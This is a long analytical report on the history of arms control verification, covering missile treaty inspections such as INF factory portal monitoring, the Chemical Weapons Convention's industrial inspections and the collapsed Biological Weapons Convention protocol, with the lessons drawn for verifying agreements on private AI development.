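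Inspectors had four hours after landing to name a site, and the hosts had to take them there within a day. In November 1990 a Soviet team landed at an air base in California and only then revealed it was going to Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The team wanted to check that nobody had secretly reopened a closed cruise-missile range there, according to the Deseret News' *Soviet team pays Dugway a surprise visit* (1990).

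On site, inspectors mostly counted and measured. In practice, managed access meant that the hosts escorted them everywhere, checked their equipment, and put soft covers over the warheads during counts to hide the design. At the end of an INF inspection, the teams prepared two original copies of the report and each side kept one.

New START allowed 18 inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, were at bases with deployed weapons, and eight, called Type Two, were at sites that held only non-deployed ones. Like SALT II, START had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, but New START limited the warheads actually deployed. The two sides therefore exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. On a Type One visit, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads.

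The treaty also provided for an exchange of telemetry from up to five missile launches a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought this unnecessary for verification, but some senators insisted on it because telemetry had mattered so much under START.

When inspectors and hosts disagreed, they first tried to settle the matter on the spot. If they failed, they referred it to their governments, which could take it to a joint commission in Geneva. The INF Treaty's commission spent much of its first 18 months on practical problems that inspectors had reported. In December 1989 it produced a long agreement on matters such as how to patrol a fence and how to measure a missile stage.

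### Telling the SS-20 from the SS-25

The hardest of these problems was telling two Soviet missiles apart. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, which had a range of a few thousand kilometres, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union planned to keep making. Both came from the same factory, at Votkinsk near the Ural Mountains, and their first stages were essentially the same. American officials told the Los Angeles Times (*San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, 1987) that spy satellites could not distinguish the two missiles. Both left the factory sealed in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railway wagons, so the Soviet Union could have gone on making SS-20s and shipping them as SS-25s.

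The negotiators needed a difference between the SS-20 and the SS-25 that inspectors could measure. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history of the inspections. Much of the American operation at Votkinsk depended on measuring that 20-centimetre difference. The Americans' X-ray machine, CargoScan, measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while the missile stayed in its canister on the wagon. Eight times a year, the Americans could also have a canister of their choice opened, so anyone hiding an SS-20 risked exposure with every shipment.

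Beyond Votkinsk, inspectors had to check that no SS-20s were hidden at SS-25 bases, and they used a neutron detector to do it. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their radiation differed. Fujimoto and Benz cite the detector as a creative solution to a verification problem. For SS-25 bases that had never held SS-20s, the Soviet Union agreed to open the roofs on request and roll the missiles out for American satellites to photograph. An American official suggested to the Los Angeles Times that the United States would time its requests for sunny weather.

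CargoScan caused the most serious dispute of the treaty's early years. By January 1990 the Americans considered the machine ready, but Soviet officials objected over X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile came out of the factory and the Soviet side would not let it through the scanner. The two teams agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound, where it stayed under constant watch for eight days. On 9 March Soviet officials announced that they were taking it away. The American commander protested, had it photographed and asked to see inside the canister, which the Soviet side opened. Two more wagons left that day without a scan.

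The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, they agreed after five days on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the measurement, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. The Americans had some check throughout, because they could still measure by hand and open a canister. It also helped that the dispute was about a machine and a rule that both sides had already accepted in writing.

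The inspectors needed only permission to measure one physical difference between the missiles that the Soviet side could not easily fake. They did not have to understand how either missile worked. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that there is yet any measurement for AI that experts could repeat and check against an agreed standard.

### Trying out the instruments

Sometimes the two sides tested a method together before relying on it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 the US Senate still had not approved it, partly because Americans doubted that distant seismometers could measure a Soviet explosion accurately enough. In that year's Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September.

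The Americans wanted to use a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet experts preferred seismometers, which did not require foreigners to drill near their bombs. The scientists used both methods on both explosions and could compare the results. The experiment gave the negotiators a procedure that both sides had tried, though it did not check whether anyone was complying with a treaty. The two sides signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty finally took effect that December.

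At the March 1988 meeting, Obukhov also made an unsuccessful Soviet proposal for a joint experiment to test whether instruments on nearby ships or helicopters could detect nuclear-armed cruise missiles aboard a warship. The Americans already believed the method would not work, because shielding could block the radiation, the ship's reactor or other nuclear weapons could mask it, and a crew could swap conventional missiles for nuclear ones the day after an inspection. Obukhov replied that nobody could know the result of an experiment in advance. Nitze told him that if no adequate method existed, the United States would not agree to formal limits on these missiles. START left them out, and each government instead made a separate political declaration of how many it planned to deploy, with no inspections to check it.

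### Soviet inspectors at a private factory

The United States wanted to monitor the gates of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, so it had to offer similar access in return, and it offered plants owned by private companies. The Soviet negotiators had thought the offer was a bluff, according to a senior American official, and accepted it only in the final minutes of the last session in November 1987. Secretary of State George Shultz would not name the plants until the companies and the local members of Congress had been told.

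The Soviet Union chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until June 1987. *Utah Town's Residents Are Ready for the Russians* (1987), in the Los Angeles Times, reported that two weeks after the November session a local company spokesman still did not know how the inspectors would operate. Three-quarters or more of the company's work at Magna involved missiles, including motors for the MX and Trident 2, America's newest long-range missiles, which the treaty did not cover. Soviet officers would live beside the site for up to 13 years while this work continued.

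Neither side's inspectors could enter the factory they were watching. Each side had up to 30 inspectors to monitor the exits day and night and patrol the fence. At Magna the fence was two miles long and enclosed 185 acres. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out in a typical week, and anything big enough to hold a Pershing II had to leave by a single road. The inspectors could examine cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the approximate size of the missile's first stage, while American escorts watched and confirmed their measurements. They could not examine smaller loads, which spared Hercules most of the disruption and kept its other products largely out of sight.

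Washington secured Hercules's cooperation through months of practical work. The On-Site Inspection Agency put a small team of technical managers, contract specialists and security staff at the plant. It arranged with Hercules to build the fence, and the company's employees and senior managers all received training on the treaty and security. Planning took place in simultaneous talks between the two governments, within the American government, and between the government and its contractors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. A week before the inspectors arrived, the agency's director praised Hercules for its "cooperation", which had followed a difficult start.

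Another contractor, General Dynamics, had to be ready for surprise inspections of its San Diego factory, which made launchers for cruise missiles. The company got only four hours' notice. It then had to provide meals, beds, guides and security for an event involving about 100 people, and the Pentagon reimbursed its costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*.

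Both companies had strong reasons to accept this, since the government was the customer for their missiles. A company less dependent on government business might have gone to court. Koplow (1988), a law professor, warned at the time that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, limits the inspections that the US government can promise to a foreign power.

So a rival could inspect a privately owned American factory, even one doing secret work, but the government had to get the company's cooperation, train its staff and pay some of the costs. Private employees also did much of the inspecting. At Votkinsk, the Hughes Technical Services Company supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans under a government contract. But the INF Treaty covered very few private sites, all of them in the arms industry. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*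 (1993) calls the INF factory inspections one of the few exceptions to the rule that arms control left private industry alone.

The American inspectors at Votkinsk stayed on under START. New START dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

### What random visits can catch

No inspectorate can visit every site every year, so it matters how likely a limited number of visits is to expose cheating. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, 5 of them are in violation, and inspectors visit 10 at random. The chance that they miss all five violations is

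(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58.

The first fraction in this product, 90/100, is the chance that a given violating site is among the 90 the inspectors skip. The second, 89/99, is the chance that they also skip another violating site, given that they skipped the first, and so on for all five. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 42 per cent, assuming that the inspectors recognise a violation when they see one and the hosts have no time to hide it.

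If the violations continue and the inspectors draw a new random sample each year, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 80 per cent after three years.

Now suppose the country leaves the five violating sites off its list. It declares the other 95, which all comply, and the inspectors find nothing wrong at any of them. The table shows the chance of catching a violation in one year for a country with 100 sites, 5 of them in violation.

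| Violating sites on the list | 5 visits | 10 visits | 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23% | 42% | 68% |
| One | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An incomplete list of sites does more damage than a small inspection quota. Cutting the quota from ten visits to five roughly halves the chance of detecting a violation, but inspectors can make up for that by inspecting over a longer period. If the violating sites are left off the list, the chance is zero even if inspectors visit every listed site every year. An incomplete list is also worse than no inspections in one respect, because a run of clean reports may persuade the other side that nothing is wrong.

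The result is the same whether the government hid the five sites or did not know about them. A government was unlikely to be unaware of missiles that its armed forces had ordered, but it is much more plausible that it would be unaware of technology that companies develop for themselves. This is the strongest support from the missile treaties for the argument about private developers.

Inspectors under the missile treaties went only to declared facilities, as Baker explains, and states searched for undeclared ones mainly with satellites and spies. Such a search can be quite effective even when each site is well hidden. If intelligence agencies have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each of five hidden sites in a given year, they have a 67 per cent chance of noticing at least one that year. The list of declared facilities still helps, because a base that satellites find but the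 list omits needs an explanation.

Notifications work in a similar way. Weapons have to be transported to a secret base, and a missile seen on a railway without notice is suspicious wherever it is going. Monitoring a factory gate goes further, since inspectors can count the missiles as they come out and ask where each one went. They can then tell that missiles are missing without finding the secret base. Gate monitoring works only if inspectors know about the factory and there are few enough factories to watch.

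When a satellite picture is ambiguous, the next step is to inspect the site. A challenge inspection is a visit to any site the inspecting country suspects, whether or not it is on the list of declared sites. In 1987, American officials used the term for some of the INF Treaty's inspections, but these covered only facilities once associated with the banned missiles. A true right of challenge would have exposed every secret site in both countries to foreign inspection, and neither government wanted that for its own sites.

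### The record

Baker reviewed the public record of the INF Treaty, START and New START and found no major failure of verification. Across the three treaties, he counted only one accusation by either state that the other had secretly attempted a serious violation. The United States mostly confirmed that Moscow was complying, and Russia's complaints were fairly minor or poorly supported.

This is a good record, but it is a weaker test of inspections than it seems. Neither government is known to have tried the most dangerous violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. The inspections may have deterred them, or they may have seen little point in having even more warheads. The record would also leave out any violation that stayed secret.

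The one serious accusation came in 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States said that Russia had developed and tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it. A technical analysis in *The Moratorium That Was None* concludes that the missile's range was well inside the banned band. Baker tentatively thinks that American verification was adequate in this case, and he gives most of the credit to national technical means. Inspectors could not have helped much, because the treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections. Monitoring at the factory gates ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that had taken over the work.

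The United States detected the missile but could not persuade Russia to give it up, and withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019. Verification may have passed Nitze's test, but it did not save the treaty, and better inspectors probably would not have either.

New START broke down without any comparable discovery. The United States and Russia agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, shortly before it was due to expire, but inspections did not resume. On 28 February 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending parts of the treaty, including inspections and data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

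The Americans were now counting Russian warheads from a distance, much as they had in the 1970s, and their conclusions became less definite. In an assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government judged that Russia may have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. An inspector allowed to open a missile of his choice could have compared its warheads with the declared figure, but this could not be done by satellite, and Russia had stopped sending the lists that gave this figure.

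In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year after it expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February.

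## Chemical and biological weapons: private industry under inspection

Under the missile treaties, foreign inspectors visited a few American arms factories that depended on government orders. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in April 1997, opened thousands of ordinary chemical plants to foreign inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, also bans weapons that a commercial factory could make, but it has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them collapsed in 2001. Private companies run much of the chemical and biological industries, so comparing the two treaties is a good test of whether private ownership stops verification from working (step 4 of the argument).

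### Sorting chemicals by danger

A treaty cannot simply ban the ingredients of chemical weapons, called precursors, because industry needs many of them to make medicines, pesticides and other products. The CWC's negotiators sorted weapons and precursors into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A state may keep small amounts, but only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 consists mainly of precursors. One of them, thiodiglycol, goes into both mustard gas and ink. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have large commercial markets. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The treaty also covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, since their owners might convert them to make weapons.

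A plant's output determines whether its government must declare it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends the inspectors. The rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, with Part VII covering Schedule 2 chemicals, Part VIII covering Schedule 3 chemicals, and Part IX covering other organic chemicals.

| What the plant handles | Declared above | Open to routine inspection above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
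|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating drug (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Precursors in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
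| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

For a Schedule 2 chemical, the declaration gives the plant's address and capacity, how much of the chemical it made, used, imported and exported, what the chemical was for, and how much it expects to handle next year. Each government also reports its national imports and exports of the chemical, country by country, so a shipment should appear in two governments' figures. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the declaration need only give the plant's output as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

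Most American companies had even less to report. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would oversee the process, told senators in April 1997 that about 2,000 plant sites would file declarations, according to the hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). More than 90 per cent of these sites made only unscheduled organic chemicals, he said, and would fill in a three-page form, mostly with an address and a production range. Breweries and wineries were exempt.

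The government doesn't need to know how a company makes its product for any of these forms, but it does need to know where the plants are and roughly how much they produce. This is much less than the second step of the argument requires, which is that each government declare fully what it has.

### Routine visits

Inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant check that its output matches the declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there or diverting the declared chemical to weapons. They can examine storage tanks, feed lines, control equipment and waste treatment, but only the outside of the reaction vessels. They can take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. After the first visit, the OPCW and the government normally conclude a facility agreement, which sets out how inspectors will work at that site. Reinsch promised that his department would first ask each company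 which rooms and procedures it wanted to keep out of sight.

Visits to the less dangerous plants are rare. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals combined, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. The limit of 20 applies to any country with 340 sites or more. The United States expected to declare at least 1,800, so a given plant had about a 1 per cent chance of a visit each year. If five of the 1,800 were breaking the treaty and the OPCW chose at random, it would have about a 5 per cent chance each year of visiting at least one of them. The OPCW improves these odds by favouring plants with more worrying chemicals or equipment, but routine visits alone would still be unlikely to catch a careful cheater.

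### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, even of an undeclared site, which the missile treaties did not allow. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X* gives the host at least 12 hours' notice of the site before the inspectors land. The host must bring them to the perimeter within 36 hours of landing and let them inside within 108 hours. Because this could give the host five days to remove evidence, the treaty requires it to record vehicles leaving the site, starting 12 hours after the inspectors land. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can watch the exits, search departing vehicles under managed access, and take air and soil samples. They cannot search people on foot or their private cars.

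Once inspectors are inside, managed access allows the host to remove papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals are present. The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. A host that withholds something must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

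Kathleen Bailey, who worked at a US national laboratory, told the Senate hearing that this would not stop spies. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, her colleagues had taken samples outside the building and worked out the propellant's ingredients and details of how the plant made it, all of which were classified. She added that the analytical instrument kept recoverable traces even after cleaning, and that an inspector could collect a sample with a modified ballpoint pen. Reinsch replied that escorts had procedures for controlling the instrument and that his department would manage access, but this barely addressed the pen. Her test shows that inspectors can learn secrets despite managed access, so governments and companies had to decide whether they could accept that risk. The chemical industry's main association had decided that its members could.

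By 2021 no member had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well they would work, and the OPCW's record in private industry comes from routine visits. A request has to explain the suspicion and include the information behind it, which may deter governments whose evidence comes from spies.

### The law between the inspector and the company

The treaty binds states, which in turn bind companies through domestic law. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives the government the necessary powers, according to DESNZ (2016), the British energy department's guidance for plants facing inspection. The United States ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997, but the Bureau of Export Administration issued its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which require companies to report and to admit inspectors, only on 30 December 1999. For more than two and a half years, the US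 government had been committed to making declarations about private plants but lacked these rules for collecting the information.

An American company can refuse to let inspectors in because the Constitution restricts searches. Reinsch expected most companies to agree to inspections and said the government would always get a search warrant if a company refused. The treaty accommodates such restrictions by requiring the host country to give as much access as its constitutional rules on property and searches permit.

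Many countries' laws do not yet fully cover declarations and inspections. In an OPCW (2024) survey, 113 states had laws that fully covered the declaration of ordinary organic chemical plants, and 110 had laws that fully covered access for inspectors. The organisation has 193 members, so more than 40 per cent lacked complete powers of access. Some of those countries probably have little chemical industry to inspect. The negotiators also expected that some governments would not know of every plant in their country, and let them ask the OPCW for help in compiling the list.

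The OPCW has no direct power over companies in San Francisco, whether they make chemicals or AI models. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, complains that it cannot make an AI company there hand over its tests of a model's knowledge of chemical weapons. But American law compels chemical companies there to report, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI.

### Why the chemical industry supported the treaty

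Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the senators that his members had worked on the treaty for about 20 years and had begun with many of the same worries as its opponents. They helped write the rules on records and inspections, tested the declaration forms and ran practice inspections at their own plants. Their top priority was protecting confidential business information, and Webber thought they had succeeded. Only about 200 American facilities would have to both report and accept routine inspections.

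They also had money at stake. Three years after the treaty took effect, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. A White House paper, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, gave the association's estimate that American companies could lose $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, roughly 1 per cent of the industry's annual exports of about $60 billion. That would have been enough to interest the companies affected, but it does not easily explain two decades of work, most of it done before anyone could know whether the United States would join. Webber also spoke of the industry's responsibility to keep its products out of weapons, and an industry that made ingredients of nerve gas had an obvious interest in protecting its reputation.

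Support was not unanimous. The witness from Dixie Chemical, a smaller company, feared that competitors could copy its methods if someone saw how it arranged its production line or what temperatures it used. He worried much less about the paperwork. The large companies that dominated the association's board had presumably weighed the risk to their own secrets too and reached a different conclusion.

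### Why biology was harder to inspect

The BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. If two laboratories kept the same anthrax strain in the same kind of freezer, one to develop a vaccine and the other a weapon, only the second would be breaking the treaty. An inspector would have to judge what each laboratory intended to do with the strain.

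Measuring quantities is little help in verifying controls on biological weapons. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021), a presentation by the US Commerce Department's head of treaty compliance, observes that chemical inspections and nuclear material accounting both rely on counting critical materials, and offers the bacterium *E. coli* as a counterexample. One cell weighs about a picogram, or 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, and can divide every 15 minutes. With unlimited food and space, it could grow to a kilogram in 12 and a half hours, since that takes about 50 doublings (2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵). A declaration threshold of a kilogram, or even a gram, would therefore mean very little.

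In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. It combined annual declarations of facilities that could serve peaceful or military purposes, investigations of suspected violations, and visits that did not require an accusation. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no changes could make it acceptable. His speech is in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

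Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of facilities potentially relevant to the treaty, and that their number and locations often changed. He had no hope of a full and accurate inventory that would stay complete. The US government was telling its negotiating partners that it could not guarantee a full list of relevant facilities on its own territory, which is very close to the fifth step of the argument about private developers. Mahley said that in chemistry, by contrast, relatively few plants make the important precursors. These substances are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment, and finding an undeclared plant would be suspicious in itself.

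Mahley thought a cheater would have little to fear if governments declared only some of their biological facilities and inspectors visited only some of those. Most visits would also go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which were the least likely to be building weapons.

### Trade secrets, biodefence and export controls

Mahley also objected to the protocol because of commercial confidentiality. A drug plant's capacity can reveal how big a market its owner expects, and its layout can reveal why it is efficient. Hiding these things from inspectors might make an innocent company look guilty. The heads of three American industry associations, for pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and animal health, had made similar complaints. In a letter that Brown quotes, they described the proposed clarification visits as "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would endanger research and business.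 However, Seachrist reported in the trade publication *BioWorld* that industry representatives favoured extensive declarations together with challenge inspections based on a specific suspicion.

The second American concern was biodefence, the research into vaccines, detectors and other protection against germ weapons. This work often requires handling the same agents an attacker would use. The United States had the largest programme described by any participant. Mahley argued that declaring all of it would reveal too much, while exempting parts of it would let other countries hide weapons work under the same exemptions. The transparency–security trade-off therefore arises at a government's own laboratories, even when no private company is involved.

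Export controls divided the members further. In the Australia Group, supplier countries coordinate restrictions on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Mahley quoted a demand that such arrangements end for countries that joined the protocol, and replied that the BWC was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty". Another delegation had proposed dropping the references to confidential company information because only a few advanced countries cared about it.

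An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, that the United States was the only country at the final session that did not support the protocol. The new Bush administration's review had found 37 problems with it. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. She was defending her own record, but the Clinton administration had at least supported annual declarations and several kinds of visit.

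Brown reports that during an earlier American trial visit, the visitors picked up a limited amount of proprietary information and became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even though the hosts offered alternatives. The organisers concluded that it was "almost impossible" to show that a facility was not doing weapons work. The site belonged to the government, so private ownership cannot have caused the difficulty.

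Daley notes that the BWC still had no standing verification system in August 2026. Dando and Whitby (2025) think rapid improvement is unlikely and expect any serious improvement to require declarations, visits and inspections like those of the CWC. CSIS (2004), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers drew up detailed plans for trial inspections of commercial sites. Their work is evidence that at least some experts did not consider biology impossible to inspect, although a plan for a trial is much weaker evidence than a successful trial.

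### Biopreparat and the visits to Pfizer

The worst known violation of the BWC took place inside an organisation that posed as civilian. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty. Officially it made vaccines and other medical products, and some of its plants did, but its institutes also secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons for the Ministry of Defence. An opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing later described the Soviet programme as a violation "on an almost unimaginable scale". Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

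Western governments learned much of this from people rather than from satellites, which could photograph the buildings but not show what was growing in the fermenters. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. After he described the programme, Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet Union for access, and their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991.

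Biopreparat was a state organisation, and the Soviet military knew about its work because the military had ordered it, so a law requiring Biopreparat to report to the government would have achieved nothing. Its civilian cover worked because vaccine factories and biological weapons factories can use much of the same equipment. That overlap would be equally useful to a government that wanted to hide a weapons programme inside a private company.

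In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites. The Americans wanted to see former Biopreparat plants, so they had to offer civilian sites in return, much as they had offered Hercules in exchange for Votkinsk. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quotes a Russian defence official as saying that Russian experts inspected companies belonging to the drug maker Pfizer on 48 hours' notice, and that American pharmaceutical producers reacted extremely negatively. The official was accusing Washington of moving dubious research abroad for the benefit of drug companies, so this account may be biased. But the companies' later objections to a protocol are consistent with their having found the inspections unpleasant.

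These visits show that the United States could open private drug plants to Russian inspectors even without a verification treaty, but they did not establish that Russia had stopped its biological weapons programme. According to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, thought the arrangement had "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for the Soviet programme or for the activities it had inherited and continued.

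### Vaynman and Volpe's two variables

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a more general explanation for the different fates of these treaties. They argue that nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limit some weapons and not others. They propose two variables to explain the difference.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical features, whether the two versions need different development and production, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, a rival has to monitor more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, an inspector who looks at one thing is likely to learn about many others.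 Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". It is the worst case because the rival must look closely and the host would reveal too much by allowing it.

The paper classifies 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, and examines what happened when states tried to limit them. AI is not one of the 24 and appears only in the conclusion, as a forecast.

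| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Military integration | Civilian integration | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Easy | Low | Low | Declassified US intelligence estimates |
| Chemicals | Hard | Low | High | Specialised weapons, but a widespread industry |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hard | High | High | Microscopic agents, shared equipment, many uses |
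| AI | Hard | High | High | Forecast only |

Missiles provide the best evidence of the four, because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles still used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and still launched from open pads, while missiles were kept in silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and SALT followed. Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe show that the analysts pointed to changes in the rockets themselves.

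Chemical weapons fit the theory fairly well. Few military units handled them, so visiting a chemical plant revealed little about the rest of the armed forces. The main secrets at risk were commercial, and companies pressed for inspection rules that would protect them. Biotechnology is less clear. Vaynman and Volpe put it in the dead zone after the molecular biology revolution of the 1950s, yet they also describe both biological and chemical weapons as niche weapons whose civilian relatives are everywhere, which makes the two technologies look alike. Both are hard to tell from civilian products, but chemical inspectors have lists, tonnages and a limited number of recognisable plants to work with. This seems to explain much of the difference between the two, and a simple high or low score conceals it.

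For AI, Vaynman and Volpe reason that any sign of military use would be hidden in a system's code, and that armed forces and companies will both use AI throughout their work. They conclude that states should try to limit behaviour rather than capabilities, though they admit that states could then respond only after the damage is done. Their reasoning is plausible but untested, because no AI treaty has succeeded or failed. Where AI falls among other technologies also depends on what the treaty would limit. Daley places the large clusters of chips used for training between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are big industrial installations but are also used for many unrelated kinds of work.

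### Why only one treaty obtained inspectors

Private ownership alone cannot explain the difference, since private companies were central to both treaties, and some of the same companies were involved. The White House paper lists the American pharmaceutical and biotechnology associations among the CWC's supporters, and these associations later opposed the visits proposed for the BWC. They were willing to accept inspections aimed at listed chemicals in known quantities, but objected to inspections that might extend to almost anything in a drug laboratory. Fujimoto and Benz blame the BWC's lack of verification partly on the mix of government and private industry, and they are right that companies made verification harder. But the chemical case shows that a government can overcome this with a law, a clear list and rules that protect trade secrets.

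The technology explains more, including Mahley's trouble in listing facilities and the disappointing trial at a government site. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the other governments at the talks faced the same biology and were still willing to accept the protocol, even though some had large drug companies of their own. Their support does not prove that the protocol would have caught violators, and Mahley acknowledged that many delegations valued consensus for its own sake. As with the test ban in 1963, governments looking at the same evidence disagreed about how much doubt they could accept.

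The United States also had less to gain from the biological weapons protocol. Congress had voted in 1985 to end the production of chemical weapons and start destroying the stockpile, so the CWC mostly required other countries to do what the United States was already doing. Staying out would also have cost American companies sales. The ban on biological weapons was already in force, and remained so after the United States rejected the protocol. The protocol would have added inspections that Washington considered nearly useless and that would have reached its biodefence laboratories.

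Timing probably mattered as well. Ronald Reagan's administration proposed the chemical treaty in 1984, George H. W. Bush's signed it in 1993 and Clinton's won the Senate's approval in 1997. The chemical industry was involved throughout. The biological protocol reached its decisive session six months after a change of president, when the affected industries already opposed the visits it would require. If Harris is right about what Clinton would have done, the United States could have signed the protocol, though it would still have needed the Senate's approval.

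## Nuclear safeguards: a state's duty to know its private firms

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a government to find out roughly what its chemical plants produce. Nuclear safeguards require more. They are the accounts and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them from civilian nuclear material. A government under safeguards must keep a running account of all the country's peaceful nuclear material, whoever owns it. Since 1997, many governments have also agreed to look for certain nuclear research that they neither fund nor control. No other treaty in this history deals so directly with private work that a government may not know about.

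### Checks within a state and checks between states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as having nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members promise to have none, and IAEA inspectors check that they keep this promise. Panda and McKeon call this intra-state verification, as distinct from arms control between states. They note that people writing about AI usually apply the idea to the computing power a country uses to train or run AI.

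The government is usually the main suspect in IAEA inspections, although the term "intra-state" could suggest that the inspectors help it watch its companies. A national authority watches the companies, and the IAEA checks that authority's work.

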